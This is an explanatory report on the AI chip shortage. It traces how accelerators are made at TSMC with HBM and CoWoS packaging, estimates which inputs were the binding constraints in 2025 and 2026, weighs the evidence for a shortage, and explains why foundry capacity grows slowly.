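# The AI chip shortage: limits on supply at TSMC and how export decisions affect the pace of US AI labs

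## How is an AI training chip made, and how does it reach a lab?

AI accelerators are chips for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These companies design their chips but hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The finished chips go into data centres, where frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) use hundreds of thousands of them.

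Demand for accelerators currently exceeds supply. The US government also decides which foreign buyers may have the best ones, because selling them abroad can require an export licence from the Commerce Department. This raises the question of whether an American lab goes without a chip when the government lets a buyer in China or the Gulf have one, and if so, how much that slows the lab down. The answer depends largely on how chips are produced, so this section follows a single accelerator from design to data centre.

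### Design and fabrication

The first step, design, takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy think tank IAPS. Google's early TPU generations went into service 27, 15 and 15 months apart, though work on one may have overlapped with work on the next. The process may be speeding up. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom needed nine months to get OpenAI's first chip of its own from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the foundry. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls that a record.

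Engineers design a chip for a specific process node, which is one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. The foundry supplies data for that node and rules that the chip's layout must follow. Node names such as "3 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations more than measurements of anything on the chip. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use versions of TSMC's 4 nm process, which belongs to the 5 nm family, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5 nm, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3 nm.

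TSMC then prints the design onto wafers, discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a sort of stencil for one layer's pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and chemicals etch away the material under the gaps. The fab (fabrication plant) then washes off the remaining coating and starts the next layer. It builds the transistors first, then the metal wiring that connects them. Each of the hundreds of steps treats the whole wafer at once, so the industry measures capacity in wafers per month, not chips.

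The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies, some of which have defects. The fraction that pass testing is called the yield. Epoch AI estimates that yields at advanced nodes typically range from 50 to 85%. Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect.

### How many accelerators come out of one wafer?

Nobody outside TSMC and its customers knows the exact numbers, but a rough calculation is easy enough. Take a die of 800 mm², say 25 mm by 32 mm. That is an assumption, chosen because the largest AI dies are about that size. Assume also that each accelerator needs two of them, as Nvidia's Blackwell does. The outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which leaves a working diameter of 294 mm. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

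N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the working diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the disc by the area of a die and gives about 85. The second takes off the partial rectangles around the rim, about 23 of them. That leaves 62 candidate dies.

At an assumed yield of 70%, a little above the middle of Epoch AI's range, about 43 of the wafer's dies work, enough for 21 or 22 pairs. A few of those will fail in packaging, the step that joins dies to memory. At an assumed packaging yield of 97%, the wafer produces roughly 21 accelerators.

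The number of accelerators per wafer depends heavily on the assumed yields and the number of dies in each accelerator. For a two-die accelerator, a die yield of 50% and a packaging yield of 95% give about 15 per wafer, while yields of 85% and 99% give 26. On the middle assumptions, a wafer would yield 42 accelerators if each used a single die of the same size. The order of magnitude is still reliable enough to convert export decisions counted in chips into wafers. An order for 100,000 two-die accelerators needs roughly 4,800 wafers. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, the processor silicon in each accelerator costs under $900.

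### Memory and packaging

Memory makes up most of an accelerator's component cost. A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so every leading accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, connected vertically through the silicon, and placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in quantity. Nvidia's H100, its top chip of 2024, has 80 GB of HBM, and the more recent B300 has 288 GB. Epoch AI estimates that components for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $31.5 billion for HBM and $7 billion for processor wafers.

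TSMC joins the memory and the processor in a process it calls CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It cuts up the processor wafer, picks out the good dies and sets them next to the HBM stacks on an interposer. This thin layer of fine wiring lets them exchange data far faster than they could through an ordinary circuit board. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, the base that connects it to everything else.

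Packaging can't start until the HBM arrives, so a late memory shipment delays finished processors. When a package fails, the working dies and memory inside it are lost too. The older version of CoWoS has a yield of 95 to 99%. Blackwell needs a newer version, which Epoch AI models as having a somewhat lower yield, so the 97% used in the wafer calculation may be slightly too high.

### How long it takes

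Epoch AI estimates that processor dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. Both figures count back from the shipping date and don't measure how long each step takes. The fabrication figure is uncertain, since Epoch AI assumes 10 weeks (with a range of 8 to 14) in its dataset on chip components and gives 12 in an accompanying FAQ.

The 10-week and 16-week figures probably differ partly because they start counting at different points. The 10-week figure starts when the wafer is complete. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and more testing take about another eight, for a total of 9 to 12 weeks. The 16-week figure fits better if it includes some of the fabrication time. Because the 10-week figure excludes fabrication, an order placed today takes considerably longer than 10 weeks to fill.

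After an accelerator ships, a manufacturer such as Foxconn must build it into servers and racks before it can be used. Foxconn is based in Taiwan but has been building factories in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for Nvidia (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). Epoch AI's lags do not include this stage, and Nvidia may book a sale when the server maker takes the chip, before it reaches a data centre.

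The delivered machines then have to be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, said in May 2025 that a machine began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Including the earlier steps, it takes between three and seven months to turn a finished wafer into a working accelerator, not counting server assembly.

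Because of this delay, a large share of the computing capacity sold across the industry is not yet running. The same Epoch AI analysis estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, but only 12 million were if they take two.

### Who leads each step

Most of these steps have one dominant firm, though its share depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of revenue among pure-play foundries (those that only make chips for others) at 75% in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter. Both figures include older, simpler chips for cars and appliances. TSMC's share is nearer 90% at the advanced nodes that accelerators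 need.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, gives 2025 market shares for several other steps. One is supplying TSMC with the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The most recent memory figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The server figure is Foxconn's own, given by its chairman, Young Liu, in an October 2026 interview with CNBC that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried in *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026).

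| Step | Leading share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced-node wafers | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI servers | Foxconn, about 40% | October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
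| Cloud infrastructure | Top three companies, 63% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Memory is the only row in the table where the ranking of firms looks unsettled. In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 64% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Samsung had 15%. Samsung then more than doubled its share in a year. There has been no comparable shift in advanced wafers.

### How a lab gets its chips

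A lab can buy accelerators, rent them, or have its own designed. Labs with a rich parent company, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, mostly use the parent's hardware, but these two have to share it with the rest of the company. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute (the calculating capacity available to train and run models) goes to its cloud business. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has relied mainly on its two Colossus data centres in Memphis.

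OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, partly because a few large technology companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and finished the year with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic had less, though probably the equivalent of more than a million, rented from several providers. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

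Custom chips are designed for one company's workloads, usually with a specialist firm that turns the design into something a foundry can make. Broadcom has long done this for Google's TPUs. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the TPU. OpenAI's chip with Broadcom, Jalapeño, is more limited because it is for running models, not training them.

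The routes overlap. Anthropic can use custom chips without designing them, because it rents Trainium from Amazon and TPUs from Google. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026).

In these arrangements, the lab hardly ever has a contract with TSMC. TSMC takes orders from firms that bring it a chip design, and for most of the chips a lab uses, that firm is Nvidia. Nvidia orders the wafers and packaging, buys the HBM, and sells the finished chips to server makers and cloud companies. A lab that rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft is therefore at least two contracts away from TSMC.

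Companies that design their own chips still depend on outside suppliers. Google and Amazon rely so heavily on partners for manufacturing and packaging that, as Epoch AI notes, chips still awaiting shipment do not appear on their balance sheets. Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom for its TPUs. So even a company that designs its own accelerator often relies on another company to place its orders with TSMC, while a lab that rents chips has no orders there and depends on its cloud provider to deliver.

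## Which part of the supply chain is scarce, and is there really a shortage?

Every accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and packaging, and extra supplies of one can't make up for a lack of another. Let W, H and P be the wafers, memory and packaging capacity available in a month, and w, h and p the amounts that one accelerator needs. The number of finished accelerators is then

N = min(W/w, H/h, P/p)

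Output equals the smallest number of accelerators that the supply of processor wafers, HBM or packaging allows. Suppose TSMC has 5,000 processor wafers for a two-die accelerator. At 21 accelerators per wafer, the figure from the earlier calculation, that is enough for 105,000. If there is enough HBM for 70,000 and the packaging lines can handle 60,000, output is 60,000.

| Case | Wafers allow | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Finished accelerators |
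|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 105,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Twice the wafers | 210,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| A third more packaging | 105,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| A third more packaging and half as much HBM again | 105,000 | 105,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Packaging is the binding constraint here, meaning the scarcest input, which alone sets output. Doubling the supply of wafers would only leave more dies waiting for packaging. Increasing packaging capacity by a third would raise output, but only to 70,000, when the HBM runs out. The binding constraint can therefore change from year to year, even while buyers experience one continuous shortage. It can also differ between chips, because a GPU made at 4 nm uses no 3 nm wafers.

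This matters for exports because a chip sold abroad competes with a chip for an American buyer only over inputs that are scarce.

### What ran short in 2025

To find which input limited AI chip production in 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used. It estimated the number of chips from financial filings and analyst reports, for instance by dividing revenue by an assumed price. It added the inventory that Nvidia and AMD were holding, then used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to convert the total into wafers, dollars of HBM and packaging capacity.

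It then estimated the total supply of each input. For wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3 to 5 nm chips by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other foundries. For HBM, it used Micron's published estimates of the market's size. For CoWoS, it used outside estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and interpolated linearly between them.

Epoch AI also adjusted for production time, because a chip that shipped in January 2025 began as a wafer the previous autumn. For 2025's chips, it counted wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and memory and packaging from about November 2024 to November 2025. It estimated world supply in those windows at 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, $31.6 billion of HBM and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers.

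Many of these numbers are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI set a lowest, highest and most likely value for each uncertain quantity. The simulation then drew a random value for each, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. Epoch AI's headline figures are the medians across the runs.

The four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025.

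The packaging result is stronger evidence of a shortage than the HBM result. Epoch AI measured CoWoS use against capacity, so a share above 90% means the packaging lines were nearly full. It measured HBM use against the size of the market, which is roughly what buyers spent. Accelerator makers' share of that spending would be high even in a glut, because hardly anyone else buys HBM.

Most of the remaining 88% of advanced wafers became phone, laptop and server processors. TSMC could, in principle, shift wafers from this large pool of other work to AI, but it had no such pool in packaging.

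### Why 3 nm wafers became scarce

This had changed by March 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that wafers for TSMC's N3 (3 nm) family were one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. They described packaging as "tight but easing".

Most accelerators in 2025 used TSMC's older 5 nm family, while N3, its 3 nm process, mainly served phones and PCs. Then accelerator designers moved to N3 at almost the same time. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, at 4 nm, to Rubin, at 3 nm. Google made the move with its seventh-generation TPU, Amazon is making it with Trainium3, and AMD was already using N3. Supporting chips are moving too, including Nvidia's Vera CPU, which is paired with Rubin GPUs, and the switches that connect those GPUs.

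Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and project that it will take 86% in 2027. Both figures include CPUs and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators. Part of the projected rise comes from phone makers moving to 2 nm, which they had partly planned anyway. Chiam and colleagues also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at over 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, by getting extra wafers out of existing machines and sending some process steps to other fabs. TSMC can't add more capacity quickly because it has to build the cleanrooms first.

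Smartphone production is the obvious source of extra wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. That assumes there is enough memory and packaging for them.

Those figures imply only about 6 Rubins per wafer, far fewer than the 21 in the earlier calculation for a Blackwell-type chip. Each Rubin probably also needs some of those supporting 3 nm chips, and yields may be lower on the newer process, but these may not explain the whole gap. At that rate, an order for 100,000 Rubins would need about 16,000 wafers, compared with 4,800 for the Blackwell-type chip. Any estimate of how many wafers exported chips use therefore depends quite heavily on which chip is exported.

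### How both analyses can be right

Epoch AI's 12% is the share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers used for accelerators in 2025. SemiAnalysis's 60% is the share of N3 wafers alone in 2026, and it includes the chips around the accelerator. Both figures could be right, since AI companies could use a small share of all advanced wafers one year and most of a single node the next if they all chose the same node.

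Packaging capacity also grew very fast. Estimates used by Epoch AI put the capacity of TSMC's CoWoS lines at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AsiaAI.FYI newsletter item based on a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives a figure of about 130,000 for the end of 2026. Designers can also send some packaging work to specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor, or to Intel, which has a rival process called EMIB. When packaging becomes less scarce, the next scarcest input limits supply, as in the third row of the table.

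However, "easing" did not mean that TSMC would have spare packaging lines. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans packaging and wafer capacity together, because it has no reason to build packaging capacity for wafers it can't produce. A slightly wrong forecast for either could make packaging the tighter of the two again.

### Why memory is hard to expand

HBM is on both lists of scarce inputs, partly because it needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and phones. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026, and to rise again after that.

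The extra silicon goes on the features that make HBM fast. Vertical connections run through each memory die and take up area that could have held memory cells. The circuits for a much wider data connection take up more. Stacking also multiplies losses. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving the process, the chance that all 12 survive is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so roughly one stack in nine fails and takes good dies with it. (The 99% is only an illustration.)

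SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of 2026 DRAM demand, measured in bits. If each bit of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of other DRAM, HBM uses over a fifth of DRAM wafer capacity, which leaves much less for the rest of the memory market.

Each new generation of accelerator also needs more memory than the last. Chiam and colleagues put the increase from Blackwell to Rubin at 50%, with roughly another fourfold increase in Rubin Ultra, the version after that. Even if Nvidia sold no more GPUs, the move from Blackwell to Rubin would require 50% more HBM. Nvidia is also asking for higher speeds, which memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields.

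Memory makers could in theory switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and they had good reason to while HBM earned much better margins. But by early 2026 the general memory shortage had raised DRAM prices so much that DRAM margins were close to, or even above, those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues think accelerator designers would probably have to pay more to get extra HBM, with the higher prices appearing mainly in 2027 contracts.

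If shipments of consumer devices such as phones and PCs fell by 25%, the freed production lines could meet about 27% of the year's HBM demand. The DRAM no longer needed would equal nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but the same lines would make only a third as many bits of HBM. SemiAnalysis expected shipments to fall by only 10 to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for that.

### The bottlenecks in late 2026

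Packaging supply did not ease for long, if at all. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, an analyst asked about competition from Intel's EMIB packaging. Chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and welcomed the competition, because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. This implies that packaging was holding back at least some wafer orders.

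Wafers were short too. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm wafers and its CoWoS packaging remained in short supply. The pressure had also spread to less advanced parts of the industry. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported that outside packaging firms and foundries that make older kinds of chips were raising their prices. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, was also short of optical components and circuit boards. EconoTimes is not an especially strong source, but its claim is consistent with the other reports.

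The input that limits supply probably depends on the chip. Blackwell doesn't use N3 wafers, so packaging and HBM are its likelier limits. For Rubin, Trainium3 and the newer TPUs, the limit could be N3 wafers, packaging or HBM. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, and Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Supplies of the different chips are still linked, because they share packaging lines and memory suppliers, and TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers.

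### The case against a shortage

Some people have disputed that there is a shortage of AI chips. They argued about it most in 2025, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers first refusal on chips that would otherwise go to China and certain other countries. The bill made little sense unless American customers couldn't get enough chips.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Nvidia denied ever depriving American customers of chips to serve foreign ones. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell quoted both statements in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, and called the shortage a problem that does not exist.

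Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seemed to contradict this on an earnings call. "The buzz is, everything is sold out," he said, adding that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals, according to *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

Sold-out cloud rentals prove that installed computing capacity is scarce, but not that chips are. A cloud company rents out chips it has already installed, so it can sell out even if Nvidia could deliver another 10,000 GPUs next month. The company might lack a building or a power connection, or just need time to install the machines.

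According to Transformer's summary, the policy analyst Paul Triolo noted that companies often wait months for advanced GPUs, but that this may be normal for a product that takes months to make. He's right that a wait alone is weak evidence of a shortage. Stronger evidence would be a wait that grows well beyond the production time, or a seller that starts turning orders away.

Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS (the think tank that also published Howell), took the opposite view. He argued that since 2022, customers had been willing to buy many more Nvidia chips than TSMC had managed to make.

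### Prices, orders and company statements

A shortage means that buyers want more than sellers can supply at the going price. Normally the price rises until some buyers give up. That has happened in memory, and TSMC's Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he was jealous of one competitor's 86% gross margin. TSMC has been more restrained. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much, but his customers could not survive it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a much smaller rise. As long as TSMC charges less than the keenest buyers would pay, a shortage of wafers will show up mostly as unfilled orders.

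Rental prices are freer to move. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that on-demand GPU prices were still rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old and would normally have become cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis had also asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found that everything was already taken. Triolo's point about lead times can't explain this, because those Hoppers were already built and installed. But his other distinction still applies, because a working Hopper becomes more valuable whether the shortage is of new chips or of the power to run them.

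Order figures relate more directly to chips but are harder to interpret. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November 2026, according to Shilov, which is more than a year of revenue at its current rate. These are Nvidia's own obligations, not orders from its customers. They reflect how much business Nvidia expects, and that expectation could be wrong.

Even a true order backlog could overstate demand, because customers who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Wei seems well aware of this. He told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own, lower estimate of demand.

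TSMC's statements are the best evidence on that lower estimate because they concern wafers and packaging directly, not rentals. In October 2025, three months after Kratsios's statement, TSMC's capacity was very tight in both, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. In June 2026 Wei said that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October 2026 TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for customers' finances and access to power, and that it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). Wei said he could not tell whether the gap was widening or narrowing, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

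TSMC had good reason to sound confident about demand in its October statement, because Asian chip shares were falling over interest rates, doubts about AI funding and calls to slow AI development. But it is also spending heavily in the expectation of that demand. It raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and it would lose a great deal if the demand were not there.

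Supply is also growing quickly. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. There can still be a shortage despite this growth if buyers want more chips than NVIDIA can supply.

If Kratsios meant that buyers could get what they wanted for the next two years, his forecast was already doubtful for packaging in 2025 and wrong by 2026. He may have meant only that the government's plans did not require more chips, which market data can't really refute. Triolo's distinction between chips and rentals is still useful, mostly as a warning about which evidence to trust.

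### When power would be the limit instead

The smallest input also sets the limit at the data centre, where running compute depends on the chips delivered, the space to house them and the electricity to run them. Suppose a company has a gigawatt of power and each accelerator needs 2 kW, including cooling and networking. It has enough power for 500,000 accelerators. Chips are the constraint if it has received only 400,000, but if it has received 600,000, power is the constraint and 100,000 chips sit idle.

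Whether chips or power are scarcer matters a great deal for export policy. Selling some chips abroad could slow American labs considerably if they had powered data centres waiting for chips, but would slow them little or not at all in the short run if they had no power to run more.

If electricity were what limited AI computing across the United States, chips would pile up in warehouses and buyers would ask Nvidia to postpone deliveries. Chip rental prices would keep rising while the wait for new chips got shorter. A gap between chips sold and chips running would suggest a power shortage only if it grew faster than sales, because the normal delay in installing chips also produces a gap.

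Chiam and colleagues wrote that power was one of the main constraints earlier in the AI boom, but they thought silicon had overtaken it by March 2026. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said one of the large cloud companies had told him that it began working on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. TSMC had also looked into turbines, cooling systems and server racks and found no serious problem.

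A cloud company that wants more chips has a motive to tell its supplier that everything else is ready. TSMC has since sent its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, and in October 2026 Wei described the feedback as good, according to the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*. This is still a chip manufacturer's account of other companies' buildings, so it is weaker evidence than utility records or the cloud companies' own figures would be.

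CoreWeave's faster installation of new machines during 2025 also supports this, since it would have been difficult without power and space ready in advance.

The scarce part can also vary by location. A late grid connection might leave one company with idle chips in Texas while another has an empty, powered data hall in Ohio. The first could ease the mismatch by renting space from the second or delaying its next chip order. But contracts and construction schedules slow these adjustments, so chips can be scarce nationally even while some sit unused because they lack electricity.

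## Why can TSMC not simply make more, and when will supply catch up?

TSMC has plenty of money to expand. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice its investment budget for the year, according to the earnings-call transcript 张 published. Time is the bigger obstacle. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Deciding to build one today would therefore add almost nothing to next year's chip supply.

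### From a forecast to a working fab

TSMC first estimates demand by asking chip designers and cloud companies what they expect to need and comparing the total with its own view of the market. In January 2026, TSMC told analysts that customers now begin working with it at least two to three years before production. On that timetable, planning for chips made in 2026 began around 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

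TSMC then has to build the fab. Its core is the cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the wafers. The building also needs purified water, special gases and a very steady supply of electricity. In the United States, permits can add to the wait. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth fab and first packaging plant in Arizona.

TSMC has to order the machines, which the industry calls tools, well before the building is ready, because toolmakers need time to build them. Technicians then install and connect them. A wafer has to go through every step, so a shortage of one kind of tool limits the whole line.

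Finally, TSMC has to qualify the line, which means running test wafers and adjusting the tools until the new fab's chips work as well as those from existing fabs. Output then rises over several quarters. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, entered volume production at the end of 2025, but it brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an idea of how long the later stages take. TSMC had completed the building by January 2026 and planned to install the tools during the year. It expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months after finishing the building.

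Some projects are faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, probably because TSMC is adding to a large existing site. Developing a completely new process, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, according to Wei.

### How much TSMC is spending

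TSMC's capital spending (what it pays for buildings and tools) fell after 2022 and barely changed in 2024, just as AI demand was growing rapidly. According to SemiAnalysis, spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about $36 billion |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) |

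Fabs take a long time to build, so the low spending of 2023 and 2024 probably explains a good part of the shortage in 2026.

TSMC has raised its 2026 budget by about $8 billion since January. In TSMC's July call, Wei attributed the increase to higher customer demand and more expensive tools. Because the tools cost more, some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. Capacity for N2 also costs substantially more than capacity for the same number of N3 wafers a month, so spending can double without wafer output doubling.

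Between 70 and 80% of the 2026 budget, or roughly $42–51 billion, is for advanced process nodes. Another 10 to 20% is for packaging, testing, photomasks and other items. Packaging used to get less than 10%. Wei said TSMC moves money between wafers and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is, and that even testing machines had run short.

Despite the shortage, TSMC's capital spending has grown only slightly faster than its revenue. It was about 33% of revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and it will be 34 to 36% in 2026 if TSMC meets its budget and its forecast of 44% revenue growth.

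TSMC has not given a budget for 2027. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 张. Most of that money would add to output in 2028 or later.

### Why TSMC builds less than its customers ask for

An idle fab is very expensive because most of its costs continue even without orders. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

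A simple model shows how much capacity a cautious company should build. Suppose one unit of capacity costs c a year even when it stands idle, and earns m a year, after materials and other running costs, when a customer uses it. If p is the probability that a customer will use it, building it pays on average when

p × m > c, or p > c/m

If c is half of m, TSMC should keep adding capacity until the last unit has a 50% chance of being sold. Any unit less likely to sell would lose money on average.

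TSMC's gross margin of about 66% overstates what new fabs earn, because it includes older fabs whose tools TSMC has already written off. TSMC expected the N2 ramp alone to take three to four percentage points off its overall margin in the second half of 2026. If a new fab earned the overall margin, its production costs would be only about a third of its revenue, and if nearly all of those costs were fixed, capacity with a 35% chance of being used would be worth building. At a lower margin, that chance has to be higher. A fab approved now also needs customers well into the 2030s, and nobody can be very sure of those.

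Customers' forecasts can overstate total demand even when they are honest. If three cloud companies each expect to win the same large AI customer, each may order enough chips to serve it, and TSMC then receives orders for three times as many chips as that customer needs. Over-ordering during a shortage inflates the total further.

TSMC's interests also differ from the labs'. A lab that can't get chips may lose far more than TSMC would have earned from the wafers, but TSMC has little reason to consider that loss unless someone pays it to. It could therefore be acting sensibly and still build much less capacity than the AI industry would want.

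One reply is that customers can take on the risk themselves, by paying in advance or signing long contracts that oblige them to pay for capacity they don't use. Suppose a customer guarantees 30% of m for any idle unit. With c still half of m, building now pays when

p × m + (1 − p) × 0.3m > 0.5m

which means p only has to be above about 29%, not 50%. A company such as Nvidia, which already has hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, could plausibly offer terms like these.

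Contracts have limits, though. A three-year guarantee covers only part of a fab's life, and a customer in serious trouble may fail to pay. If demand collapsed, many AI companies would be in trouble at once, just when TSMC needed their payments. A prepayment signed today could persuade TSMC to start more fabs, but it would do little to speed up the ones under construction because TSMC already has ample cash.

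### Are the toolmakers to blame?

On 4 December 2026, TSMC held a groundbreaking ceremony for its fifth fab in Arizona. Wei told his customers that he had no spare wafers for them. He said TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers "because they did not give us enough tools" (Edser, 2026, *'They did not give us enough tools'*).

Wei then told customers to remember the faces of three senior executives and put pressure on them instead of TSMC, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). He named Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Prabu Raja of Applied Materials and Tim Archer of Lam Research. ASML supplies the lithography machines, while the other two companies make many of the machines that deposit and etch a chip's layers.

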